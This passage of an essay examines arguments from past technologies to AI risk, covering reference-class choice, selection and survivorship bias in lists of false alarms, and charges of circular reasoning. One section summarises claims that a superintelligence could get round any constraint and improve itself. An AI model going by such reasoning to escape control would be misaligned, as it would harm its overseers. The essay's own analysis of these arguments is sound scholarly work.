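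A commenter replied that we are entitled to use only the broad class of all technologies, because it has the most examples and more examples are likely to make our estimate more accurate. The commenter argued that putting AGI in a narrower class, such as self-replicating biological weapons, requires already knowing how AGI behaves, and nobody has an AGI to test. The commenter compared this to the choice facing a patient who will certainly die without a bone marrow replacement, a procedure that kills 66 per cent of patients. She can't find out in advance whether she would survive it, so she has to decide by the rate for all patients.

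This is a good reply to anyone who calls AI a weapon because of the harm it is going to do, since that classifies AI by an outcome that hasn't happened yet. But we don't therefore have to use the class of all technologies. A larger number of cases reduces only the error from having too few. A million records of house fires will give a very precise rate for houses, but that rate may still be badly wrong for a fireworks factory.

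Doctors are also right to use what they know about a patient before the treatment, such as her age and how well the donor matches. Likewise, people know some facts about an AI system before they know what harm it will do, for example that it is software, which anyone with a copy can duplicate cheaply. And if we knew nothing relevant about AGI, we would have no more reason to choose "technology" than another broad class, such as things that people say could end humanity. That class certainly includes AGI too, and it has a different base rate.

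Another commenter defended "technological progress is good" as a default rule. He compared it to the rule that lying is bad, which most people follow without believing that every lie is wrong and will set aside given strong enough evidence. He suspects that a large share of people, plausibly most, are too pessimistic about new technologies, and that this bias affects how they see AI.

Elmore can't refute this just by pointing out how varied technologies are, because even a very mixed class has a base rate. That rate is the right one to use when we know nothing else about a case, as it was for the raffle player while she was blindfolded. So the two sides disagree about whether we already know something about AI that changes the odds, as the colour of her ticket did.

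### Leaving every class

Perhaps no class of past cases is useful if AI differs enough from everything before it. *But AI is Different*, a blog post from May 2026, argues that most arguments for extreme risk from AI depend on the claim that AI is this different, and that nothing could count against that claim. The blog's owner published the post for a friend.

The friend describes three exchanges. In the first, a sceptic says that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years and can therefore control AI. The answer is that slaves had human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would have neither. In the second, the sceptic says that neither humans nor chimpanzees are strict optimizers (agents that single-mindedly pursue one goal), so we have little reason to expect AI to be one. The answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find things to optimize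 and ways round the obstacles. In the third, the sceptic says that AI systems do not yet set off a cycle of self-improvement, because progress depends on building more computing hardware. The answer is that a system smarter than us would get round constraints that we think are binding.

Each time, the believer imagines a future system so powerful that the comparison fails. The friend calls this "reference-class escape". No past case can count against the believer's view, because the imagined system is unlike anything before it. Present AI systems can't count against it either, because they are not yet powerful enough. In the friend's view, this explains why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

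The friend also argues that such predictions deserve little trust. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so an armchair argument about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable. The post adds that arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record. That claim itself relies on a reference class, philosophical arguments about the future, and the post doesn't count how many of them failed. Its one example is a passage in which Dwarkesh Patel recalls that the factions of the Russian Revolution debated intensely and still missed what mattered most for economic development.

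A reader replied that a known mechanism can justify leaving a reference class. The reader accepts the history of other technologies as a guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but thinks it would be dubious to conclude that AI won't automate all human intellectual work because electricity, television, the internet and phones didn't. In the reader's view, AI has a much clearer way of doing so. A telephone, for example, can carry an engineer's calculations to a colleague but can't do the calculations. The reader admits that reasoning from concepts is unreliable, and defends it only because no other method looks better for questions such as whether humans will lose control.

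Another reply came from Luci, which identifies itself as an autonomous AI agent with a stake in the question. Luci argues that the friend's point that we can't be confident AI is different applies equally to the claim that it is relevantly the same, so placing AI in a class with past technologies needs as much justification as taking it out. Luci concludes that we should be very uncertain, and that uncertainty favours caution when the stakes are so lopsided.

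The claim that "AI is different" can be tested if the speaker names a difference that can be checked. Suppose a bridge has carried every lorry for fifty years, and a driver arrives with one three times as heavy as any before. She is right to ignore the bridge's record, because too much weight makes bridges collapse, and an engineer can calculate whether this one will hold. If she said only that her lorry was special, the engineer would have nothing to check. Bengio's claim in Toronto that AI could design improved copies of itself resembles the claim about the lorry's weight, since researchers can measure how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. The claim that a superintelligence would overcome any obstacle is more like saying only that the lorry is special.

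Even a good reason to exclude something from a reference class doesn't establish how likely it is to cause harm. The heavy lorry may still cross safely. Someone who shows that AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that affects the danger has removed one reason to expect safety, but still has to give a reason to expect disaster.

### Rules for choosing a class

Peirce's rule is to fix the class before looking at outcomes, which is hard with famous technologies because everybody already knows what happened to them. The next best thing is to define membership by what people could have known when each technology was new, and to start from a list that someone compiled for another purpose. Freitas-Groff partly did this by starting from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, but he then picked out those for which he could construct a story of something like extinction. He admits that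 this choice is subjective, and he made it knowing that none of the inventions had ended humanity. If two people picked independently from the same timeline, the difference between their counts would show how much the estimate depends on who picks.

The feature that defines the class should also be causally connected to the outcome. The lung condition shown in Reichenbach's X-ray affects whether the patient will die, whereas the first letter of his name does not. If a new chemical builds up in body fat, other chemicals that do the same are better evidence of whether it will poison people than chemicals invented in the same decade. The same requirement applies to a feature used to exclude a case from a class. Either way, the person making the argument should be able to explain what the feature does and how to check, before any harm occurs, that the new case has it.

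Finally, a speaker should report the results from several classes and the spread between them, because a single average hides that spread. The choice of average also matters. For the same classes, it changes Freitas-Groff's overall estimate of the risk of extinction over fifty years by a factor of more than 100. The estimate is about 4 per cent with an arithmetic mean, which is sensitive to the largest estimates, and about 0.03 per cent with a geometric mean, which gives much more influence to the smallest ones.

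The spread does not always affect what someone should do. In an example of Reichenbach's, a friend might be arriving by train. You should go to the station if the chance is one in three, because finding nobody there would be worse for the friend than a wasted trip would be for you, but you should stay at home if the chance is one in a hundred. If every plausible class gives a chance of at least one in three, you can go without choosing between them, but if the classes range from one in a hundred to one in three, you have to defend your choice. Similarly, someone who would demand strict safeguards against a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction can accept any of the averages in Freitas-Groff's table. Someone who would demand them only above 1 in 100 has to explain why AI is more like a new species than like an asteroid, or the reverse.

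## Checking how the past cases were collected

After choosing a reference class, most people fill it with stories they remember or with a list from a website, book or newspaper column. If the people who passed these stories on favored those with one outcome, the base rate in the collection will differ from the base rate in the class, even if every story is true.

### How retelling changes the proportions

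Suppose people gave 100 warnings about new technologies. The hazard was real in 58 cases and absent or negligible in the other 42. Writers later retell half of the false warnings as stories about needless fear. They mistakenly do the same with 5 per cent of the true ones, as when the PJ Media columnist put the hole in the ozone layer on a list of old fears. The retold stories then cover 21 false warnings and about 3 true ones. Someone who knows only these stories will find that 88 per cent of the warnings in them were false, although only 42 per cent of the original 100 were.

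For a given record, the share of retold warnings that are false depends only on the ratio between the two rates of retelling. Here, writers are ten times as likely to retell a false warning as a true one. The full record contains 0.72 false warnings for every true one (42 divided by 58), so the retold stories contain 7.2 for every true one, and 88 per cent of the retold warnings are false. The result would be the same if writers retold 5 per cent of the false warnings and 0.5 per cent of the true ones.

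Readers could calculate the share of false warnings in the full record if they knew how much more likely writers were to include a false warning than a true one, but they rarely know this. If writers were 50 times as likely to include a false warning, a collection in which 88 per cent of the warnings were false would come from a record in which only 13 per cent were. If writers were equally likely to include either kind, the share in the full record would also be 88 per cent.

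Adding more cases chosen in the same way doesn't help, as the coffee example showed, and checking the stories doesn't help much either. A careful reader might notice that a few of the hazards were real and remove those cases, but this would only raise the share of false alarms to 100 per cent.

The same record can also give the opposite impression. If a book about ignored experts includes half of the true warnings and 5 per cent of the false ones, it will contain 29 true warnings and about 2 false ones. Readers who judge by the book will conclude that 93 per cent of warnings are true.

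### Collections made to illustrate a point

Pessimists Archive, the website that both Andreessen and LeCun cite, exists to document technophobia and moral panics. Its creators write that looking back at old fears is the best antidote to new ones. They invite readers to contribute clippings and list supporters who back the project "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". An old article warning about leaded petrol would not serve this purpose, because the fear was justified.

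The number of clippings in the archive therefore gives no information about how often warnings are wrong. The archive may still be a good one, just as a museum of shipwrecks can be accurate in every detail even though a visitor can't use it to work out what share of ships sink. Whether someone who generalizes from the archive is also arguing in a circle is a separate question.

The archive also mixes different kinds of mistake. The Pessimists Archive newsletter covers campaigns against beepers and the Walkman, and a hundred years of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs. But it also reproduces a 1987 headline about students leaving computing because the "fad" was fading. The people behind that story underestimated computers but didn't warn that they would hurt anyone, so their mistake isn't evidence that people exaggerate danger.

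Louis Anslow, the archive's author, applies its history to current disputes. According to the introduction to his Pac-Man article on Freethink's *Louis Anslow* page, officials' warnings about video games and children "were never proven true", and officials may be making the same mistake with social media. An unproven warning may still be true, so counting this one as a false alarm would require evidence that the games were harmless. One headline on Human Progress' *Pessimists Archive* page is "Banning Smartphones, Social Media and AI Like ChatGPT is Stupid". Anslow uses history more modestly in an article about an American attempt to ban fake photographs in 1912, where he looks for mistakes that people regulating AI-made images could avoid. A single case can be useful for that, because he doesn't need to know how common such mistakes are.

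The titles of some collections show how the cases were selected. An example is the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). The council says it wants to separate proven risks, such as cigarettes, from scares with little or no scientific support. The review includes only scares judged unfounded, so the class is outcome-defined, and if the council made no mistakes, 100 per cent of the scares in it would be unfounded. By contrast, *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed* (Vickers, Mokyr and Ziebarth, 2016) makes a claim about a proportion in its title. To support "largely", a writer needs to count the predictions that came true as well as those that failed.

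People who want others to heed warnings select cases too. Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy wrote a book about "Cassandras", experts who had strong data for a prediction of disaster but whom other experts dismissed. According to Big Think, they searched history for such people to learn which predictions to take seriously. One of their cases is an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. A professional stock picker who reviewed the book (Bayesian Investor, 2018) objects that thousands of similarly competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company. The reviewer ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones.

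His objection applies to any attempt to learn from successes alone. Suppose 1,000 analysts, all with good data and qualifications, each warn about a different company, and five of the companies nearly collapse. An author can then tell five impressive stories about experts whom nobody believed, but their data and qualifications don't distinguish them from the other 995 analysts.

### Technologies that disappeared and harms that have not appeared

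A list of technologies can mislead even if its compiler was not arguing for a conclusion, because people tend to abandon dangerous technologies and later forget them. Suppose that 70 of 100 new technologies are harmless and 30 are dangerous, and that people give up 24 of the dangerous ones within a few years. Someone who counts the technologies still in use will find 76, of which 70 are harmless, and will report that 92 per cent of technologies are safe. But a technology that has only just appeared has not been through this selection, so its chance of being harmless should be estimated from all 100, which gives 70 per cent. Using the 92 per cent figure instead is survivorship bias, the same error that the visitor to the old town made about builders.

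People listing past technologies can easily leave out the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women before its maker stopped selling it. Few people under fifty have heard of it, whereas everyone knows about trains and radio.

This distortion depends on people giving up dangerous technologies more readily than harmless ones. If they had abandoned 80 per cent of each kind, 14 harmless and 6 dangerous ones would remain, and the harmless share would still be 70 per cent. People sometimes drop harmless technologies because of a groundless fear, and a technology that nobody uses can't build a safety record. A speaker who thinks this has happened often could argue that the technologies still in use make new ones look more dangerous than they are, but would need examples.

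A compiler can also count a case too early. As an earlier example showed, recent technologies inflate the share of safe ones if harm takes decades to appear. Recent warnings can likewise inflate the share of false alarms, because a true warning about a slow harm looks false at first. The council's 1998 review of unfounded scares included mobile phones on the ground that there was no evidence of serious health effects from routine use, but few people had used one for long by then. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, reports that most later reviews found that mobile phones were probably not dangerous in the first ten years of use. Those reviews did not settle whether longer use is harmful, and many chronic diseases take more than ten years to develop.

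Whether a past case counts as a false alarm or a near miss can depend on later events. In October 2014, airlines removed several passengers who had flu-like symptoms and some connection with Africa, in case they had Ebola. All of them had tested negative by the time Sandman (2015), a risk communication consultant, discussed the removals, and most experts, officials and journalists called them false alarms. Sandman pointed out that if a traveller from West Africa ever infected others on a plane, people would look back on the earlier removals as near misses.

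A warning that first appears true can also turn out to be false. When American regulators required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, they had good evidence that it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists later concluded that it does not affect people in the same way. An early count can therefore include too many false warnings or too few, and using old cases corrects both errors.

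### Mazur's 31 warnings

A fair count needs past cases from a list compiled without regard to how they turned out. Mazur planned to use such a list for his 2004 book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*. According to his grant summary on Grantome, he intended to take an existing collection of more than 40 case studies of public warnings and judge, with at least two decades of hindsight, which warnings had been valid.

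Edward Lawless published the collection in 1977. His team identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news reports about a technology had worried part of the public, then chose 45 for detailed study. They meant the 45 to be representative but did not follow specific criteria closely. They left out routine transport accidents, industrial fires, dangers at work and nearly all matters of government security.

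From these cases Mazur took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971. They included warnings about fluoridated water, the insecticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, the notice of a seminar he gave, adds asbestos, X-rays and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, reports that Mazur judged 18 of the warnings to be about real threats to health and the other 13 not to be.

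The 18 valid warnings make up 58 per cent and the 13 others 42 per cent, as in the example of 100 warnings above. If writers were ten times as likely to choose any given false alarm as any given valid warning, a record like Mazur's would be enough to produce a collection in which nearly nine out of ten warnings were false.

With only 31 cases, chance alone could have moved the result a long way. If the cases were a random sample from a large pool of similar warnings, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 41 to 74 per cent for the share of valid warnings, and from about 26 to 59 per cent for the share of false alarms. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples.) Mazur's count is therefore compatible with a small majority of false alarms, but not with a large one. If 70 per cent of the warnings in the pool were false, a random sample of 31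 would contain 13 or fewer false ones only about once in a thousand tries.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for how Lawless's team picked 45 episodes from more than 200. We don't know whether they preferred dramatic cases or ones with plenty of documents. They also considered only alarms that reached the popular news, which excluded a worried engineer's memo to his manager and any danger that nobody noticed until people were hurt. By 1977 the outcomes of some cases, such as thalidomide, were already known. Still, Lawless could not have known how all the cases would look thirty years later, and he was not collecting examples of foolishness or foresight.

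Mazur's judgements are another source of error. Informed people can disagree about three cases out of 31, and if three of the warnings he called valid were really false, the count would be 15 valid and 16 false. "Most warnings are false" would then be true of his sample.

Mazur also searched the cases for features that would have helped people tell true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were more often true than those that came from a government agent or a citizens' group. Warnings were also more often true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health threats. The amount of publicity made no difference, and warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be true as the rest.

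The reviewer at Resources mentions an important exception, Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring*, which lacked both features that Mazur associates with true warnings. Carson had some scientific training but was not working as a researcher at an institution, and her readers remembered recent alarms, including the true one about thalidomide and one about weedkiller on cranberries that Mazur considers false.

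Mazur looked for these features in cases whose outcomes he already knew, so some of them may fit by luck, like the birth years in Peirce's sample of eminent people. To check, a researcher would have to apply them to warnings that Mazur did not use. The finding about research institutions is plausible, because scientists there have to show their evidence to colleagues, but Mazur drew it from his 31 cases, so those cases cannot also confirm it.

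### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a suspected danger before the science is settled, say that it leads governments to regulate risks that do not exist. To test this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm or as over-regulation, and accepted that description for four of them.

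Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few books and reports supplied most of the list. Of the 88 cases, 28 appear in the council's review of the greatest unfounded scares, according to the sources Hansen and Tickner cite for each case.

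They call a needless regulation a "regulatory false positive", and a case must meet two conditions to count as one. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Later evidence must also give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase comes from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67 to 95 per cent confidence. For each case they looked first for reviews by international scientific bodies, then by national ones, and used journal studies only if there were neither. If these disagreed, they usually rejected the claim that the alarm was false.

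The table counts the cases in each of their categories.

| Category | Why they put a case there | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | The hazard or people's exposure to it is uncertain, or the evidence is disputed | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | 28 | 32% | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | Someone raised an alarm, but regulators took no action | 11 | 13% | The MMR vaccine and autism |
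| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered one harm and overlooked others | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Measures against one risk could create another | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | The case meets both conditions | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the group accepted food irradiation, swine flu and the maize disease Southern corn leaf blight. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to sell irradiated canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no further uses for many years, although a World Health Organization review found in 1981 that irradiated food was safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner count this case as a false alarm only for consumers, because they found no similar evidence that the work is safe for those who irradiate food.

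The swine flu alarm began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and scientists knew of no earlier case in which a new strain had appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine was possibly linked to a rare nerve disease. In 1971 the government expected another ruinous outbreak of the maize disease, so it encouraged farmers to plant more. The disease returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

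Of these four cases, only saccharin and food irradiation are technologies. Swine flu and the blight belong in a count of how often governments act on mistaken fears, but not in a count of how often people misjudge new technologies. Several of the other 84 cases, such as a cholera outbreak in Peru, are not technologies either.

The figure of four out of 88 also doesn't mean that only 5 per cent of warnings are false, because Hansen and his colleagues started with warnings that critics had already called false. Alarms that nobody disputes, such as the one over thalidomide, never entered the list. Their count can show how far to trust the critics' examples. Of the 28 cases in the council's review, they accepted two as false positives and classed six as real risks. They also classed acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer, which both appear in the PJ Media column, as real risks.

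The count of four false positives leaves out some groundless alarms. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, and large studies have found no link, but the group did not count it as a false positive because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. They treated the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer the same way. Someone who wants to know whether people fear harmless things should count both. But they should not count all eleven unregulated alarms as false, because the one about the Dalkon Shield was justified.

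Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, thinks the verdicts themselves are unreliable. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) calls testing the precautionary principle against past cases an excellent idea, but says the group labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. Among other things, he says, they mistook ambiguous statistical associations for proven causes and treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. For dioxin, they relied on an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow. Anyone who follows rules like these can class even a non-existent risk as real. Cox offers this as another explanation for why the group found so few false positives.

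Hansen and colleagues published a reply in the same issue of the journal, and in 2013 Hansen and Tickner addressed the charge of subjectivity again. They concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently and find a different number of false positives, and that deciding whether a risk is real is partly a policy judgement. They argue that their method is transparent enough for others to repeat, and that the large number of cases makes them confident in their main finding that few of the alleged false positives are genuine.

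Neither point fully answers Cox. A transparent rule can still favour one verdict, and applying it to more cases repeats the bias. Hansen and Tickner seem to require stronger evidence to call an alarm false than to call a risk real. They count an alarm as false only when there is high confidence that the suspected harm is absent. Such confidence is hard to get, and they note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. But they put uncertain cases in a separate category, which was their largest, so they did not call every doubtful risk real.

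Hansen and Tickner's list overlaps with Mazur's, which gives a rough test of how far two careful judges agree. They cite Mazur as a source for seven of the alleged false alarms, but accepted none as false alarms. For two of them, the chemical spray Mace and laundry detergents, their reason was that nobody had regulated the product, so they may still agree with Mazur about the danger. But they class mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate as real risks. They leave undecided the alarm over weedkiller on cranberries, which Mazur calls false.

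If all 32 undecided cases and all 11 unregulated alarms turned out to be groundless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, or from 5 to 53 per cent of the list. If Cox is right about some of the 28 real risks, the number could rise further. The group has given good reasons not to cite acid rain as a false alarm, but its total depends too heavily on how it defines a false alarm to establish how common they are.

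Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, which are real dangers that authorities failed to act on. That comparison requires a count of false negatives by the same method, and they do not give one. The European Environment Agency's earlier volume of case studies, published in 2001, contained only false negatives. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. But a volume of ignored warnings can't show how common they are, just as Pessimists Archive can't show how common needless fears are.

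### Deciding whether a warning came true

Mazur and Hansen's group knew which harm to look for, such as cancer or birth defects, but this is often unclear for the warnings that people like to retell. In *The Doomers Were Right*, a blog post from October 2025, algon33 goes through some of the usual examples and argues that the predicted effects happened. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make educated people worse at reciting epic poems from memory. algon33 also claims, without offering evidence, that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

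algon33 doesn't conclude that people should have stopped any of this. The post grants that the prophets got many details wrong, and that books, looms and coffee shops brought enough benefits to be worth it. But the blogger adds that this is a judgement by someone who grew up with the results. People who valued reciting poetry and singing together might look at modern life and think that the warnings had come true.

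The post can be read as a reason to ask what each speaker predicted, how severe the predicted harm was, and whether the result was bad. Power looms ruined hand weavers but did not leave everyone without work, so a person counting warnings must know which of these outcomes the speaker predicted. algon33 contrasts the correct prediction that coffee shops would breed rebels with the exaggerated prediction that they would destroy society. Even when the facts are settled, people may judge them differently. A king and a republican could agree about everything that happened in the coffee houses and still disagree about whether it was a disaster.

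Most retellings leave these questions unanswered. If a writer counts a warning as false whenever people are now glad to have the technology, almost every warning about a surviving technology will count as false, since people rarely keep one they would rather be without. If the writer counts a warning as true whenever anything like the prediction happened, almost every warning will count as true, because a widely used technology changes so much that some change will match a vague fear. algon33's examples have this weakness too. The blogger took them from an imaginary opponent's speech, so they cast doubt on some famous "false alarms" but don't show that past warnings were usually right.

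People are less likely to disagree in this way about deaths and diseases than about the decline of memory or manners. Both sides in the dispute about AI agree that human extinction would be a disaster, so differences in values hardly matter there. They matter more for milder warnings, such as the warning that people who rely on AI will forget how to write. In fifty years that may have happened, and most people may not consider it a loss.

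### What the counts imply about overestimation

The premise at issue is P1, that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies. Mazur's count is the better test of it, because he did not choose his cases from complaints about false alarms. In his sample, 42 per cent of the warnings concerned hazards that were not real. This does not support "usually", although the interval includes a small majority of false alarms. It also counts against the claim in *Dossier* that the historical record is "nearly one-sided", at least for public warnings about health.

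However, neither study measured how much people exaggerated the dangers that were real. According to a government assessment in 1996, most American forests showed no known damage, but acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains. The risk was therefore real, although critics of the alarm said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. But anyone who had expected most forests to die overestimated the risk. If all 18 of Mazur's valid warnings were exaggerated in this way, people overestimated the risk in all 31 cases. P1 would then be true without exception, even though more than half of the hazards were real.

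So the counts do not refute P1, but they leave it too weak to justify dismissing a warning about AI. That would require past warnings to have been mostly groundless, not just exaggerated.

P1 also covers dangers that nobody warned about in time, but both studies include only cases that began with an alarm. Suppose that, besides Mazur's 31 cases, 10 technologies that the public thought harmless hurt many people. If none of his valid warnings was exaggerated, people would have overestimated the risk in 13 of the 41 cases, or 32 per cent. The 10 is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the missing cases, but any number above zero lowers the share.

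A researcher could get a better count by collecting every warning about a new technology in certain newspapers from, say, 1955 and 1965, and recording who gave it, what harm they predicted and how large they expected it to be. Two experts could then judge each prediction independently, using a definition of "false" that the researcher fixed beforehand. The result would still be about the technologies of the 1950s and 1960s, so anyone applying it to AI would have to explain why AI belongs in the same class as those technologies.

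## Testing the argument for circularity

Los says that Andreessen and LeCun have to assume that AI is safe before their examples can count as evidence about AI. They could not answer this charge by adding more examples of the same kind, whereas a speaker with a biased list of past technologies could in principle find a better one.

### Los's charge step by step

Los starts from the examples that the two men give: fire, writing, printing, trains and computers. In his view they all turned out to be safe, and that is why they work as examples. Someone who warned that airships were too dangerous for mass transport was right, so nobody cites airships as an exaggerated fear. The same goes for food additives that turned out to cause cancer. The examples therefore don't support P1, which is about new technologies in general. They support only a narrower premise:

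- P1*: People usually overestimate the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe.

If P1* takes the place of P1 and the rest of the argument stays the same, C1 no longer follows, because P1* is about one group of technologies and P2 puts AI in another. It is like arguing that most patients who recovered from an operation feel well, that Anna will have the operation tomorrow, and that Anna will therefore probably feel well. To close the gap, the speaker has to replace P2:

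- P2*: AI is a technology that turned out to be safe.

P1* and P2* together support C1. But whether AI will turn out to be safe is the point in dispute, so nobody who worries about AI will accept P2*, and nobody can yet know it. A speaker who did know it could simply say that AI is safe, without citing any history.

P1* is hard to deny because it is close to true by definition. If a technology did almost no harm, then everyone who predicted serious harm overestimated the danger. We can know this without studying any history. P1* holds only for technologies that somebody feared, because if nobody feared a technology, nobody overestimated its dangers.

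P1* isn't quite true by definition, because a risk is a chance of harm, and a dangerous thing can turn out well by luck. If a drunk driver gets home without an accident, the friend who tried to take his keys did not overestimate the risk. To count a fear of this kind as exaggerated, a speaker has to show that the danger was small, not just that nothing happened.

Los considers the reply that most technologies belong to the safe group anyway, so AI probably does too. He thinks this could be true only if most inventions were safe from the start or if inventors and institutions judged risks very accurately, and he finds both improbable. He argues that if most inventions were safe from the start, it would be hard to explain why anyone set up regulators. But a country could want regulators even if only one invention in twenty were dangerous, just as towns have fire brigades even though most houses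 never burn down. The claim that most technologies are safe is P3, and someone could try to support it with a fair count. If the count supported P3, they would have a reason to expect AI to be safe without assuming P2*.

### The same charge in probabilities

Let S stand for "AI is safe" and O for "people overestimate the risks of AI". P(S) is the probability of S, and P(O|S) is the probability of O if S is true. P1* amounts to the claim that P(O|S) is high, say 0.95. People might also overestimate the risks of a technology that turns out to be dangerous, but suppose this happens only one time in ten, so that P(O|not S) is 0.1. Then

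P(O) = 0.95 × P(S) + 0.1 × (1 − P(S)).

The result depends heavily on how safe a person thought AI was to begin with.

| The person's P(S) | The resulting P(O) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.865 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 |

Someone who is confident that AI is safe will conclude that people are overestimating its risks, and someone who thinks it is probably dangerous will conclude that they are not. C1 is more likely than not for anyone who puts the chance that AI is safe above about 47 per cent. P1* gives neither person a reason to change their mind about AI, because their conclusions repeat what they already believed about its safety.

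More examples of harmless technologies would hardly matter. Even if a speaker found enough to raise P(O|S) from 0.95 to 0.99, the pessimist's probability in the bottom row would rise only from 0.27 to 0.278.

The figure of 0.1 is open to dispute, because people can exaggerate dangers that are real, as some probably did with acid rain. If they exaggerate six in ten real dangers, the pessimist's P(O) is 0.67, so even someone who thinks AI is probably dangerous should think C1 is probably true.

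However, C1 then has little bearing on whether AI is safe. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, then learns for certain that people overestimate its risks. If people exaggerate real dangers one time in ten, she should now be about 90 per cent confident that AI is safe. If they exaggerate them six times in ten, she should be about 61 per cent confident. So assuming that people exaggerate nearly everything makes C1 easier to establish, but it removes most of the reassurance C1 could give.

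In all these calculations, each person supplies their own value for P(S). A list of only safe technologies can't change that value, but a historical record that also included the technologies that went wrong could.

### Mill's objection to general premises

P1 and P3 are about new technologies in general, including AI, so a critic might say that a speaker who asserts either premise has already made up his mind about AI. John Stuart Mill raised this objection to a much larger class of arguments in *A System of Logic* (1843). His example was that all men are mortal, the Duke of Wellington is a man, and therefore the Duke, who was then still alive, is mortal. Mill held that we can't be certain that all men are mortal while we still doubt that the Duke is, so anyone who asserts the general premise has already asserted the conclusion.

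Mill thought we could still know whether the Duke would die. Our evidence is that many other people have died, and we reason from them to him. "All men are mortal" records what we have seen and what we think we may infer from it, so offering it as the proof is like citing your notebook when someone asks how you know something.

In his introduction to the passage on the Logic Museum website, Edward Buckner calls this an "astonishingly bad argument". An examiner who has marked anonymous papers may be certain that every candidate passed without knowing that Susan was a candidate. When the examiner finds out that Susan sat the exam, she learns that Susan passed.

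Buckner's reply doesn't help with AI, because we already know that AI is a new technology and the doubt is about the general premise. Mill's objection therefore applies to a speaker who claims to be certain that all new technologies are safe, since he can't be certain of that until he is certain that AI is safe. But P3 is only the claim that most new technologies are safe. It could be true even if AI turned out to be a disaster, so a person can accept it while still doubting that AI is safe.

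On Mill's view, the real argument is that printing, trains and radio did little harm, that AI resembles them in being a new technology, and that AI will therefore probably do little harm. Neither premise is about how AI turns out, so the argument isn't circular. A critic can still object that the speaker chose unusual examples, or that being new has little to do with being safe.

Mill still advised people to state the general premise, because it brings counterexamples to mind. His example was a Roman living under Marcus Aurelius who expects Commodus, the next emperor, to be just. If the Roman asks whether he can say that all emperors are just, he will remember Nero and Domitian. Similarly, a speaker about to infer from trains and radio that AI is safe could ask whether most new technologies are safe, and would then have to think about leaded petrol.

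### Independent reasons for a premise

Many philosophers since Mill have looked for the fault in the reasons behind a premise. Douglas Walton explains begging the question through its Latin name, *petitio principii*. Two people disagree, and one asks the other to grant him some premises. If he asks her to grant what he is supposed to prove, he is begging for something he should have argued for. In the Toronto debate, LeCun could not fairly ask Bengio to grant P2*, but he could fairly ask him to grant that fast trains do not suffocate their passengers, because Bengio has good reason to believe this whatever he thinks about AI.

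On Frank Jackson's account, an argument begs the question if anyone sane who doubted its conclusion would have other beliefs that made the evidence for its premises worthless. The accountant who vouches for his own honesty begs the question in this way, because anyone who doubts his honesty has reason to doubt his word. Doubting that AI is safe gives no one a reason to distrust railway accident figures, so Bengio can rely on them as much as LeCun can.

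Jackson also suggested that arguing has a purpose besides rationally convincing the other person. Vilaró rejects this in *A Pragmatic Definition of the Begging the Question Fallacy*. We can judge Los's charge without settling their disagreement, because P2* serves neither purpose. It won't persuade anyone who doubts that AI is safe, and it doesn't point to any evidence they had overlooked.

Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, compares an objective account with a subjective one. On the objective account, developed by John Biro, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises except on the basis of the conclusion. On the subjective account, which comes from David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whether an argument begs the question depends on how a particular person formed his beliefs. According to Ritola, Sinnott-Armstrong holds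 that an argument begs the question if the person's belief in a premise depends on his belief in the conclusion or on his reasons for that belief.

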